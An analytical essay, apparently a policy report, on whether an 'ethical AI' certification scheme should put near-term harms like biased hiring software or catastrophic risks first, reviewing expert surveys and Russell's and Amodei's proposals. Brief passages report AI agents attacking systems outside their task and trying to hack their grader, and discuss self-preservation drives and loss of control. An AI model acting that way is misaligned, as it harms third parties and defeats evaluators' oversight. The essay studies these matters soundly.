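Assuming governments and organisations carry on as they are, experts rated dangerous AI capabilities, competition between developers, and weapons and cyberattacks as the most severe risks, each averaging 3.49 out of 5. Centralisation of power scored 3.47 and false information 3.44. The scale is part of the reason catastrophic and familiar risks seem almost tied. Averaging treats the steps from level 3 to 4 and from level 4 to 5 as equal, although the harm grows enormously, from at least one casualty at level 3 to at least a million deaths at level 5.

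A scheme meant to prevent the worst outcomes should look at each risk's chance of catastrophe and not at its average harm, because two risks can have the same average but different worst cases. Suppose one risk is equally likely to cause harm at level 3 or level 4, and another has a 75% chance of level 3 and a 25% chance of level 5. Both average 3.5, but only the second could kill a million people. The experts' answers show a milder version of this pattern. They gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of catastrophe and false information 12.8%, although the two averages differ by only 0.05.

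The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. If those risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against this sort of calculation because the risks are probably correlated and nobody asked the experts for a combined figure. They also say that 10% is only a convenient threshold for comparison, and that slightly different definitions of the levels could have moved some risks across it.

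Saeri and colleagues say these percentages summarise "expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". Risks such as misaligned AI have no track record from which to calculate frequencies. In forecasting tournaments that defined a catastrophe as at least 800 million deaths, estimates of its probability by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. Much of the difference from the experts' percentages comes from the higher threshold, but Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

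The way the team chose its experts probably raised the numbers too. To qualify, a person needed at least two years in a relevant role or three substantial research contributions on AI governance and risk. Some volunteered through a public form. Each expert rated only the risks they knew well, so each risk was rated by between 34 and 163 experts. People who make a career of studying a risk are likely to think it serious. That applies to specialists in discrimination as much as to those in dangerous capabilities, so the comparison between risks may be more reliable than the absolute numbers.

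Each expert picked the three risks that concerned them most from the full list of 24. If they had picked at random, each risk would have had a 3 in 24 chance (12.5%) of being chosen. Weapons and cyberattacks were picked by 26.8% of the experts, centralisation of power by 23.5% and disinformation by 22.1%. The experts favoured some risks, then, but nearly three-quarters of them left out even the most common choice. Overreliance on AI came eighth in this ranking but only twentieth for severity. A scheme that used an expert panel to set its criteria would have to decide which ranking to follow.

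The order also depends on what other people do about the risks. When the experts assumed pragmatic measures, their estimate of the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI fell by eight points to 9%, below environmental harm at 12% and inequality and unemployment at 11%. Saeri and colleagues could not tell whether the experts thought misalignment was easier to reduce or whether its estimate fell further because it started higher. They had also left the measures vague, so the experts may have imagined quite different policies.

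### Familiarity with safety research

Field surveyed the beliefs behind people's estimates of risk, and the answers fell into two clusters. Respondents in one cluster regarded AI as a controllable tool. They tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that other people exaggerate catastrophic risks. Respondents in the other cluster thought that advanced systems would develop drives for self-preservation and control, and they took catastrophic risks more seriously. The two groups disagree mostly about how AI works, which evidence could help to settle, and only partly about whose interests matter most.

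People who were less concerned about catastrophe also knew less about safety research. Among all respondents, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. (Field's abstract gives an incompatible figure, that only 21% had heard of it.) Instrumental convergence is the idea that advanced AI systems with different final goals would pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Field suggests that explaining such concepts better would help to communicate the risks. This assumes that knowledge leads to concern, but concern may instead lead to knowledge, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety.

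The comparison between professions is weaker than it looks. Safety researchers disagreed with the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, averaging 1.57 on a five-point scale, against 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. But all nine averages for safety researchers are multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only about seven of them answered. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the Cambridge fellowship where Field was working.

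At least 20% of respondents must have agreed with two statements that seem to conflict, since 77% said technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% said such risks are generally overstated. Holding both views is reasonable, because a risk can be exaggerated and still deserve attention. But a survey that included only one of the statements would have made these respondents appear to be firmly on one side.

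### What researchers would prioritise

The surveys are weakest on what experts would put first when they cannot have everything, which is what the designers of a certification scheme need to know. Grace and colleagues found that 70% of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, up from 49% in 2016. They defined such research broadly, as work mainly intended to minimise the potential risks of AI. Half the respondents saw four examples, including work on long-term existential risks, and the other half also saw a fifth, about reducing bias. Adding the fifth example made no significant difference to support. But it was only one of five, and respondents could support both kinds of work without giving anything up.

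Another question came closer to asking respondents to choose between priorities. Grace and colleagues described Stuart Russell's concern that a highly advanced AI system will give people exactly what they ask for rather than what they want. A majority (54%) called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI. Many researchers evidently distinguish a problem's importance from its urgency, as Prunkl and Whittlestone suggested they might.

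Other surveys did not ask experts to choose between near-term and long-term risks. In a survey of 475 AAAI members that O'Donovan and colleagues describe, 77% gave priority to AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over the direct pursuit of AGI. That is a choice between caution and ambition, and people could favor caution whether they put near-term or long-term risks first. *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (2019) describes two surveys, of 98 and 86 AI researchers, that asked how far respondents agreed that existential risk, economic inequality and discrimination were each "a relevant issue to consider" in AI research and development. This treats the three risks even-handedly, but respondents could agree that all three are relevant without saying which should come first.

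### Two research communities, or two specialisms

Published papers offer a different kind of evidence, because they show whom researchers work with. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) analysed 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They labelled a paper pure safety if it had only safety keywords, pure ethics if it had only ethics keywords, and mixed otherwise. They labelled each author the same way, using all of that author's papers together.

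Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of co-authorship ties were between members of the same community. If people in two groups of about this size had chosen co-authors without regard to field, the figure would have been near 50%. The links between the communities also depended on a small number of people. When the researchers removed the 400 best-connected authors, the share of ties within the same community rose to 90.7%.

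But 51% of authors with at least two papers were mixed, which is hard to reconcile with a deep divide. The 51% and 83.1% figures may not describe the same people. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety researchers' ties were with other safety researchers, and 68.2% of ethics researchers' ties were with other ethics researchers. These numbers produce a total of 83.1% only if every tie joins people from only two groups, so the mixed authors must have been left out of the calculation or assigned to one side. If they were left out, the 83.1% excludes the half of repeat authors who work in both fields.

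The 51% also needs careful interpretation, because an author with nine safety papers and one that mentions fairness counts as mixed, so people who publish more are more likely to get the label. Among authors with a single paper, only about 9% were mixed. About 45% of the papers were pure safety and 46% pure ethics, so if authors had picked two papers at random, about 59% of them would have been mixed, and more if they had picked three or four. The actual share of 51% was lower, so researchers do tend to stay in one field, but the tendency is much weaker than one might conclude from the 83.1% figure.

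Co-authorship patterns don't measure opinion. Heart surgeons and cancer specialists seldom write papers together because they have different skills and attend different conferences, which doesn't imply that they disagree about which disease matters more. The same could be true of researchers who test hiring software for bias and those who study whether models deceive their users. Roytburg and Miller propose that the separation stems from disputes over priorities, including the complaint that existential risk distracts from present harms. Their data fit that explanation, but would look much the same if specialisation were the only cause. To distinguish between the two explanations, someone would have to ask these researchers how they would divide a budget and check whether their answers match the field they are classified under. Experiments would be needed to test whether concern about one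 kind of harm reduces concern about the other.

### What nobody has asked

None of these studies reports asking experts what an AI certificate should cover. The closest is the study by Saeri and colleagues, in which experts rated "governance actors", a category that includes governments, regulators and standards bodies, as highly or primarily responsible for dealing with most of the 24 risks. This gives standards bodies a reason to act, but not a basis for choosing which risks to address first. The study also did not assess how well any measure would work or what it would cost.

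The survey answers are also getting old. O'Donovan and colleagues published in March 2026, but their respondents answered in the summer of 2024. Tech Brew pointed out that this was before the release of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Grace and colleagues did their fieldwork earlier still. Even the Delphi study ended in November 2025, so none of the four surveys reflects anything that happened in 2026. Christiano's takeover warning is more recent, but it is one person's view.

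It would be risky to guess how researchers' opinions have changed since October 2023. Between the summer of 2022 and that month, the average probability they gave to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, even though their combined forecast for the arrival of high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 to 2047.

A new survey could be much more useful to certification schemes without being larger. It could describe a particular product, such as software for sorting job applications, and ask each respondent to divide 100 hours of an assessor's time among possible harms. Half the respondents could work from a list of harms and half could write their own. The allocations would show which harms respondents would spend less time on in order to spend more on others, and comparing the two groups would show how much the list influenced their answers.

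## The case for putting near-term harms first

No one has surveyed experts on how they would divide an assessor's time, so the designers of a certification scheme have to judge the arguments. Those who would put near-term harms first think a scheme should check for discrimination, privacy loss and similar problems before it devotes any resources to catastrophes that may never happen. They offer four main premises, and someone could accept the first and reject the other three.

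### Premise 1: people whom AI harms today have a claim on an ethical scheme

Suppose the hiring software ranks a well-qualified woman below a weaker male candidate, and she loses an interview this week. She did not choose the software, and the certificate helped the vendor sell it. If the certificate reads "ethical AI" but the auditors never compared how the software ranks men and women, she has a complaint against the certification scheme as well as the vendor.

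One objection is that a present harm does not automatically take priority over a larger future one. If a certification scheme could prevent either a thousand unfair rejections this year or a million deaths in ten years, the earlier date would be a poor reason to prevent the rejections instead. *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, as saying that machines replacing humans are a more serious threat than bias, but that bias needs urgent attention now.

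Today's victims are also harder to identify than the premise implies. When the software advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the auditors can say that about ten women missed out, but they usually can't identify which ten.

AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated decisions, replies that some moral claims should not be added up. In its position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) argue that benefits elsewhere cannot simply outweigh a violation of someone's basic rights. They accept that future people matter, but deny that large numbers of them can cancel duties to people alive now.

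This reply is a strong argument against harming the candidate for the sake of the future. It is a weaker guide to allocating scarce help, because an auditor who spends the day on a different test does not violate the candidate's rights. The people who would die in a catastrophe also have rights, and if Christiano's three-year warning is correct, most of them are already alive.

Those who share the objector's concern for the future can also reply that present harms add to long-term danger. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political effects of existing AI may worsen other existential risks. Loi and colleagues suggest one route in which human rights violations erode democracy, weakened democracies fail to coordinate, and the world then cannot deal with an existential threat. They consider this about as plausible a path to collapse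 as misaligned AI.

Neither work estimates how likely such a chain is. If each of the three links had a 10% chance of following from the one before, the whole chain would have a 0.1% chance. The same arithmetic lowers the probability of takeover scenarios with many steps, so it does not favour either side. But the chain argument would support only some near-term criteria, because election misinformation weakens institutions much more directly than an unfair hiring score does.

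### Premise 2: concern about catastrophe displaces concern about present harm

In 2016, Crawford complained that fear of superintelligence distracts from sexism and racism in existing software, an early version of what is now called the distraction argument. That year, Crawford and the legal scholar Ryan Calo also published an article in *Nature* on a "blind spot" in AI research. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites the article as a source of the worry that misguided fears may divert resources.

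The argument spread in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and two open letters about catastrophic risk. A *Nature* editorial that June told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on public risk assessment, the editors described narratives of existential risk as fearmongering and asked for serious discussion of "actual risks".

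In work AlgorithmWatch had published by 2025, Loi and colleagues say that the funder Open Philanthropy directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment. They also object to multiplying even a 1% chance of extinction by a nearly infinite number of future people, because no present harm can match the total. They accept that near-term and long-term work could in theory inform each other, but think this is not possible when one side's method guarantees that its risks always take priority.

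Sinha (2026) made the same complaint in September, writing in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* that safety concerns had "completely hijacked" public and policy debate that month. The triggers were a security incident at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and the resignation of an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

The AlgorithmWatch evidence is weaker than it looks. One donor spent $336 million on alignment, but that doesn't show that anyone working on discrimination lost money, since the donor might never have funded that work. The mechanism also applies only to people who multiply a risk by the number of future people it could affect. Someone who expects an AI takeover within a few years can be alarmed for the sake of people alive today.

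Häggström, who works mainly on the safety side, points out that attention need not be fixed. News about extinction could make people take AI's effects more seriously in general, and some of the new attention and money could go toward work on bias. Two early studies fit this account, though Häggström considers neither conclusive. One found that AI ethics gained attention and resources during the rest of 2023, although much else changed that year. The other, an experiment by Friedrich, found that people who had first encountered safety concerns were more supportive of addressing ethical problems.

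#### The experiments of Hoes and Gilardi

The largest test is a set of three online experiments that Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, ran with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. Study 1 had 3,000 American participants, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans. The samples were balanced for ideology and gender.

In each study, one group read five headlines with short introductions about existential risks from AI, a second read about immediate risks, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of the *New York Times* to keep differences in writing style from affecting the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

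The table shows how the existential-risk headlines changed the ratings. The adjusted p-values correct for the many hypotheses the researchers tested, and values below 0.05 conventionally count as significant.

| What participants rated | Scale | First test | Repeat in Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1–5 | +0.28 (Study 1; p below 0.01) | +0.25 (p = 0.01) |
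| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 1–5 | +0.18 (Study 1; p below 0.01) | +0.12 (p = 0.22) |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 1–10 | +0.36 (Study 2; p = 0.37) | +0.07 (p = 0.71) |
| Impact of immediate risks | 1–10 | −0.42 (Study 2; p = 0.051) | +0.11 (p = 0.67) |

The headlines made people more worried about existential risks but did not consistently make them less worried about immediate ones. Participants in every group thought AI was more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

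The only sign of distraction is the drop of 0.42 in Study 2, which narrowly missed significance and was not replicated in Study 3. The 95% confidence interval for the Study 3 effect, calculated from the published figures, is roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a drop as large as the earlier one is unlikely among those participants. The results might have differed because half the participants in Study 2 were British, or because each person in that study rated one statement of each kind instead of all of them.

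These experiments are strong evidence against the idea that a few alarming headlines make ordinary people stop caring about bias. They do not test the effect of years of coverage, and participants could give every risk in the table a high score rather than having to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people humanise AI, adds that the result does not show what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise or regulators' attention.

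A standards committee has limited meeting time. If it has ten meetings to write its criteria and spends three on AI takeover, it has seven left for everything else, however concerned its members remain about discrimination. It is therefore much more plausible that long-term risks displace near-term harms in a committee than in public opinion. The committee could avoid this if the wider topic attracted enough money for more meetings, but no study has checked whether that happens.

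Legislation offers a partial test of the premise that attention to long-term risks distracts from near-term harms, and the evidence there goes against it. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) notes that California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes in 2024 but vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models. It concludes that fears of distraction are largely unsupported, but concedes that there may be some trade-offs. For example, removing biased material from training data may do nothing to prevent a catastrophe. The paper is not a neutral source, as one of its seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development.

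Premise 2 is also not enough on its own to show that certification should drop its long-term criteria. Time a committee spends assessing privacy is time it cannot spend assessing discrimination, so scarcity is a reason to be selective about every criterion.

### Premise 3: talk of catastrophe serves AI companies

A company that warns of its product's immense power is also advertising it. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) describes technology leaders who present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep humanity safe from it. Loi and colleagues add that profits are safe if advanced AI stays under control, and will no longer matter if it does not. A company can therefore look responsible by funding research on superintelligence, while avoiding questions about harms for which it could be liable today.

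Anthropic's stock-market launch in November 2026 shows why critics are suspicious. Anthropic had commissioned a report from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) recounts METR's estimate that the company's benchmark scores had risen as much in one year as they would previously have risen in two, with about 80% of the acceleration due to AI help with coding. METR stressed that this was very uncertain. Anthropic redacted the most useful evidence, saying it might help competitors. Safety researchers see the estimate as a warning that AI is starting to speed up its own development, but investors may see it as a reason to buy shares, which they would not see in an audit that found racial bias in a product.

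But a company's motives don't settle whether a risk is real. Fire-alarm makers profit from the fear of fire, which is a real danger. Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, suspect that the heads of AI companies may have selfish reasons for backing calls to slow down, but warn that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic. Häggström thinks the central question is whether existential risk from AI is real, and complains that critics who call it a distraction rarely explain why the arguments for it are wrong.

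Companies do not always behave as the premise predicts, either. Swoboda and colleagues observe that tobacco and energy companies played down the dangers of their products. They also cite a 2024 complaint in which whistleblowers accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop staff from alerting regulators to safety risks. A company that wanted everyone to talk about future dangers would have had little reason to use such agreements.

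Critics can also use catastrophic risk against a company. The day before Anthropic's launch, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, publicised a statement on the severe risks of the company's work. More than 1,000 people had signed it, including Nobel laureates, according to the Center's own newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The same issue reports lawsuits against AI companies over loss of control, which is hard to reconcile with Loi and colleagues' claim that long-term risks have no near-term cost for companies. The launch still raised more than $81 billion and valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, so the statement did not scare investors away. These figures don't show whether or how the warnings affected the price.

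Defenders of the premise can argue more narrowly that nobody should rely on a company to choose which risks it is assessed on or to supply the only evidence about them. That is good advice, but it applies equally to near-term harms. A fairness certificate that is easy to earn also makes a company look good, and under Local Law 144 an employer can comply by publishing an audit with terrible results. Distrust of companies is a reason to use independent assessors and demanding criteria for every risk a scheme covers, but it doesn't settle whether AI takeover should be one of them.

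### Premise 4: AI will spread as other technologies did

The most developed alternative to the expectation of superintelligence is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies too, so the word does not mean trivial. They argue that AI is a tool that people can and should keep under control, and that doing so requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs.

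Narayanan and Kapoor separate three stages that move at different speeds. Researchers invent new methods, companies turn these into products, and people and organisations adopt the products. Adoption is slow because organisations must change how they work, so the two researchers expect the economic and social transformation to take decades. The harms would then mostly resemble those of earlier technologies, such as inequality. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend preparing for possible catastrophes by building resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it.

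If this is right, designers of a scheme have time to deal with familiar harms and can add criteria for more capable systems as these appear. But a criminal who uses AI to break into a hospital's computers does not have to wait for the hospital, or anyone else, to adopt AI. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge this in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), explaining that their argument about jobs was based on slow adoption, while their argument about misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability.

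Kapoor and Narayanan's evidence for optimism comes from computer security. Programs that find software flaws far faster than any person have been freely available for years, and they have helped defenders more than attackers, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan still expect a rough transition, with schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk. They would pay experts to find flaws in such systems and tighten the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. They think trying to keep dangerous models out of circulation would gain only a few months, because freely downloadable models are so close to the best ones in capability.

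Kapoor and Narayanan want much more work on mass-casualty attacks, which belong to the long-term cluster, though mostly outside the AI companies. Their argument is therefore not really a case for putting near-term harms first. Their latest statement is similar. In November 2026, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announced a new research organisation and said that resilience "must become central" among many defences, of which alignment is only one.

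In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a July talk to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan said that the whole framework holds "unless and until" there is a break with the past, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human help. In a note that September, he argued that automating individual research tasks is a long way from this, because people would still have to do the work that nobody can specify in advance. But he wrote that full self-improvement is where human control could break down, and that it is a better target for regulation than superintelligence or the amount of computing power.

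Evidence from 2026 supports the economic part of the theory better than the rest. Kapoor and Narayanan reported in May that US growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and even some jobs that had seemed vulnerable to automation were growing. According to Narayanan, many software companies now have AI write nearly all their code but still need engineers and release products only moderately faster.

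AI research may be changing more quickly. *AI #193* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reported on 5 November that Anthropic had warned investors it "may imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. The METR estimate also supports this, but people were still directing the work, so this is not yet the closed loop that worries Narayanan.

*AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply to the essay, suggests that it is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. This is another argument from motive, and it settles no more than the one about companies did. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, more usefully distinguishes the direction of AI progress from the speed and scale of the change. Someone can doubt that superintelligence will transform the world within a few years and still expect AI to take over more and more of AI research.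 For such a person, premise 4 is a reasonable working assumption that needs regular review, and a scheme that relies on it should not fix its criteria for a decade.

### What follows for a certificate

A certifier that calls hiring software ethical makes a promise about that software, and employers act on it. A foundation that gives all its money to research on AI takeover makes no such promise, so although a candidate rejected by the software may think the foundation's priorities are wrong, the foundation has not misled anyone about the software. Premise 1 is therefore stronger for certificates than for research grants. Whatever else an "ethical AI" scheme covers, it should check the harms a product can do to the people its buyers use it on, since the possibility of a greater harm elsewhere does not make the certificate more accurate.

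This argument establishes a minimum level of checking but doesn't show that near-term harms should come first. A scheme could check thoroughly for discrimination and then spend most of its budget on dangerous capabilities. It could also avoid the obligation by giving its certificate a narrower name, since a certificate for "resistance to cyber misuse" doesn't imply that job candidates will be treated fairly.

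The comparison with legislation weakens premise 4. Kapoor and Narayanan object to drastic state action, which they say restricts activity before any harm has occurred, burdens people who are not directly responsible, and bypasses normal democratic processes. A voluntary certificate forbids nothing, so a criterion about catastrophic risk would not have the effects they fear. They also list auditing among the measures that both sides of their debate support.

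Premise 2 is most persuasive within a single audit, where the fee pays for a limited number of hours. That limit hardly matters for the hiring software, because a program that only scores job applications cannot take over anything, so the auditors need not test for that risk. But near-term and long-term tests do compete for hours when a general-purpose model can both score applicants unfairly and help someone attack a power grid. The people whom either harm would affect have a claim on the auditors' time, and the four premises do not determine how to divide it.

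## The case for putting long-term risks first

Someone can agree that an "ethical AI" certificate must cover discrimination and still want assessors to spend most of their time on catastrophic risks. The argument has four premises: catastrophes account for more expected harm, some of them leave no chance to correct a mistake, buyers will not pay for protection against them, and certification schemes must start early to have their criteria ready in time.

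### 1. Catastrophes account for more expected harm

Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. Suppose a certification scheme can add one of two criteria that cost the same to assess (all figures here are invented). The first checks software that calculates drug doses in hospitals. It has a 90% chance of working and would avert 50 deaths a year if it did, so it would save an expected 0.9 × 50 = 45 lives a year. The second tests whether a general-purpose model could help someone cause an event that kills a million people. To match the first, it would have to lower the yearly chance of that event by 45 / 1,000,000 = 0.000045, or 0.0045 percentage points.

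Even a cut in risk from 0.1% to 0.09% would save 100 expected lives a year, more than twice the 45 that the dosing check saves. But the test cannot remove more risk than there is, and it will probably remove only a small part of it. The table shows how many lives the test would be expected to save each year under different assumptions.

| Yearly chance of the event without the test | Test removes 1% of the risk | Test removes 10% of the risk |
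|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 100 |
| 0.01% | 1 | 10 |

The test wins in three of the six cases and loses in the other three, so the ranking depends entirely on numbers nobody has measured.

Experts at least have opinions about the chance of a catastrophe. The Delphi panel's estimates would put some risks above the top row, though the panel's definition of a catastrophe included purely financial ones. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) collected estimates of "p(doom)", the chance that AI ends in disaster. The highest was 99.99%, from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. At the low end, Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, said that any figure is a wild guess but that doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Some people who give such numbers mean extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society.

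There is even less evidence about how much of the risk one criterion would remove. That depends on whether the test works and whether developers submit dangerous models for certification. Certified dosing software makes a hospital safer regardless of what other hospitals buy, but a test for catastrophic misuse protects nobody if the one developer whose model would fail it never applies.

The obvious objection is false precision. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) explains that people inside an AI company can use "10%" as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Multiplying that number by a million deaths gives a result that looks exact but is based on a vague feeling.

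Defenders of the calculation can reply that uncertainty does not make the expected harm zero. If the test is equally likely to cut the risk by 0.01 percentage points or to achieve nothing, the average cut is 0.005 points, which narrowly beats the dosing check. This reply is correct but leaves out the possibility that the test does harm. A developer with an unreliable certificate might release a model that it would otherwise have held back. If that is a serious possibility, the average cut could be negative.

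People also distrust calculations in which a huge harm makes up for a tiny probability. If the event were human extinction and only the 8 billion people alive today were counted, reducing its probability by about one in 180 million a year would match the dosing check. If a hundred times as many future people were counted as well, a reduction of about one in 18 billion would be enough. At that level, almost any story about how a criterion might help would put it ahead of the dosing check, no audit could refute the story, and the scheme's designers would have no way to choose between rival stories. AlgorithmWatch's complaint about multiplying by future people is most persuasive here.

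The original break-even figure is about one in 22,000, which is outside that range. Governments and drivers already spend money on road risks of about that size. A sensible rule would be to ignore reductions too small for any evidence to support, and to take larger ones seriously even when the evidence is poor. Under that rule, expected harm is a good reason for considering catastrophic risks, but not for putting them first until there is evidence that a particular criterion would reduce them.

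### 2. Some mistakes leave no second chance

Certification schemes usually improve by correcting mistakes after they happen. If auditors pass discriminatory hiring software because they excluded incomplete records, the scheme can withdraw the certificate and change its method. This helps the next year's candidates, though not those the software has already rejected unfairly.

Fixing problems as they appear works only while people can still correct them. In Noema's *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, Stuart Russell describes a transition after which "we no longer have a say in what happens". If he is right that this is possible, the checks have to come before a system could cause it.

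#### Russell's airworthiness certificate

In September 2026 Russell proposed that governments certify AI systems before launch, as they do aircraft. He was replying to *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), in which Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for AI companies to slow, but not halt, improvements in their models' capabilities so that safety work could keep up. Under his plan, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek a wider agreement that included authoritarian states. Amodei thought that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well.

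InternetUA's *Не сповільнювати, а сертифікувати* (2026) summarises Russell's reply, which appeared in the Guardian. Amodei had compared his plan to the safety car in Formula 1, which makes every driver slow down without stopping the race. Russell rejected the comparison, arguing that safety requirements should not depend on how much time a slowdown provides. An aircraft enters service only after it has passed its tests and the government has certified it as airworthy, and the manufacturer has to wait even if that takes more than a year. Russell likened the alternative to Boeing releasing a new aircraft every year and hoping to finish the tests in time.

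Amodei's plan would give researchers a limited amount of time and accept whatever level of safety they reached, whereas Russell would require a set level of safety however long the delay. Their positions still overlap. Russell acknowledged that Amodei's essay also called for models above a certain capability level to be certified as meeting safety criteria. According to 龙's Chinese report, *Anthropic CEO谈放缓AI研发*, Amodei said in a television interview that month that evaluators could tell companies what speed they were able to keep up with, which could help set a ceiling on progress. Evaluators with the power to enforce that ceiling would be doing much of what Russell wants.

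They still disagree about what should happen if developers never produce evidence of safety. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed legislation in November that would include testing and auditing, but called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first. He also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei hardly argues for his claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Under Russell's proposal, a developer could not launch a system without first proving that it is safe.

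#### Can anyone certify AI like an aircraft?

Russell thinks the risk of losing control of superintelligent systems should be no higher than about one in 100 million a year. He says some company heads estimate it at one in ten or one in five. Even spread over a decade, a one-in-ten risk would average about 1% a year, a million times his limit.

Nobody could confirm Russell's figure by observation. To be 95% confident that the yearly chance was below one in 100 million, an observer would need about 300 million years without a catastrophe. Aircraft engineers also cannot confirm very low failure rates by waiting, so they measure how often each part fails and calculate the chance of a dangerous combination. If each of two independent control systems fails on one flight in 100,000, both will fail on one flight in 10 billion. This calculation requires long test records for the parts, a good list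 of the ways they can fail, and confidence that one failure does not cause the other.

For loss of control, AI developers lack independent safeguards, a clear definition of "safe" and adequate tests. Running many copies of a model does not provide independent safeguards, because the same input may mislead all of them. In Handelsblatt's *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* (2026), Russell concedes that "safe" is fairly easy to define for an aircraft but hard to define for AI. He proposes "red lines", meaning specific things that a system must never do. A rule against breaking into other computers, for example, is much easier to state than a general requirement to be safe. *Flying blind into the AI age* (Osborne and Barez, 2026) calls for better tools for measuring AI safety as a matter of urgency.

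Aviation also shows that certification can be both slow and wrong. Boeing's 737 Max 10, a variant of an established design, first flew in 2021, but Ostrower's *Boeing and FAA hold final meeting to clear 737 Max 10* (2026) reported in October that the American regulator was only then close to approving it. Center for AI Policy's *What Boeing's Negligence Reveals About Corporate Incentives* (2024) recounts how Boeing withheld information about a design flaw in an earlier 737 Max from regulators, and how two crashes killed 346 people. Certification did not reflect that aircraft's actual safety, though regulators were able to ground it afterwards.

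Russell could answer that all this is a reason to withhold certificates from AI, not a reason to release it without them. That answer is strong for a government, which can forbid the release, but much weaker for a voluntary scheme, because a developer refused a certificate can release the model anyway.

The timing of the check matters too. Amodei's essay describes an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, including Hugging Face's. They also tried to hack the "grader" that was evaluating them, so they were dangerous while under assessment. A certificate needed only for launch would come too late for a system like that. AI Brief's *Stuart Russell warns AI regulation may wait for disaster* (2026) reports that Russell, in a June column, wanted minimum standards to apply before companies build such systems as well as before they release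 them.

The same incident shows the limits of the irreversibility premise. Nobody was hurt, the economic damage was minimal, and the companies could learn from it. Many long-term risks will probably produce smaller failures first, and society could recover from many of the catastrophes, including a cyberattack that costs $100 billion. Irreversibility is a good reason to require advance approval for systems that might escape human control, but it doesn't justify treating every long-term risk the same way.

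### 3. Buyers will not pay to protect everyone else

Voluntary certification needs customers who value the certificate. In another invented example, a stricter safety audit would add $1,000 a year to the price of an AI model for each of its million customers and lower the yearly chance of human extinction by one in a million. If anyone would pay $10 a year for that reduction in their own risk of death, each customer would be getting $10 worth of safety for $1,000, so they would buy a cheaper model without the audit. Yet if they all bought the audited model, the world's 8 billion people would gain $80 billion worth of safety a year at a total cost of $1 billion.

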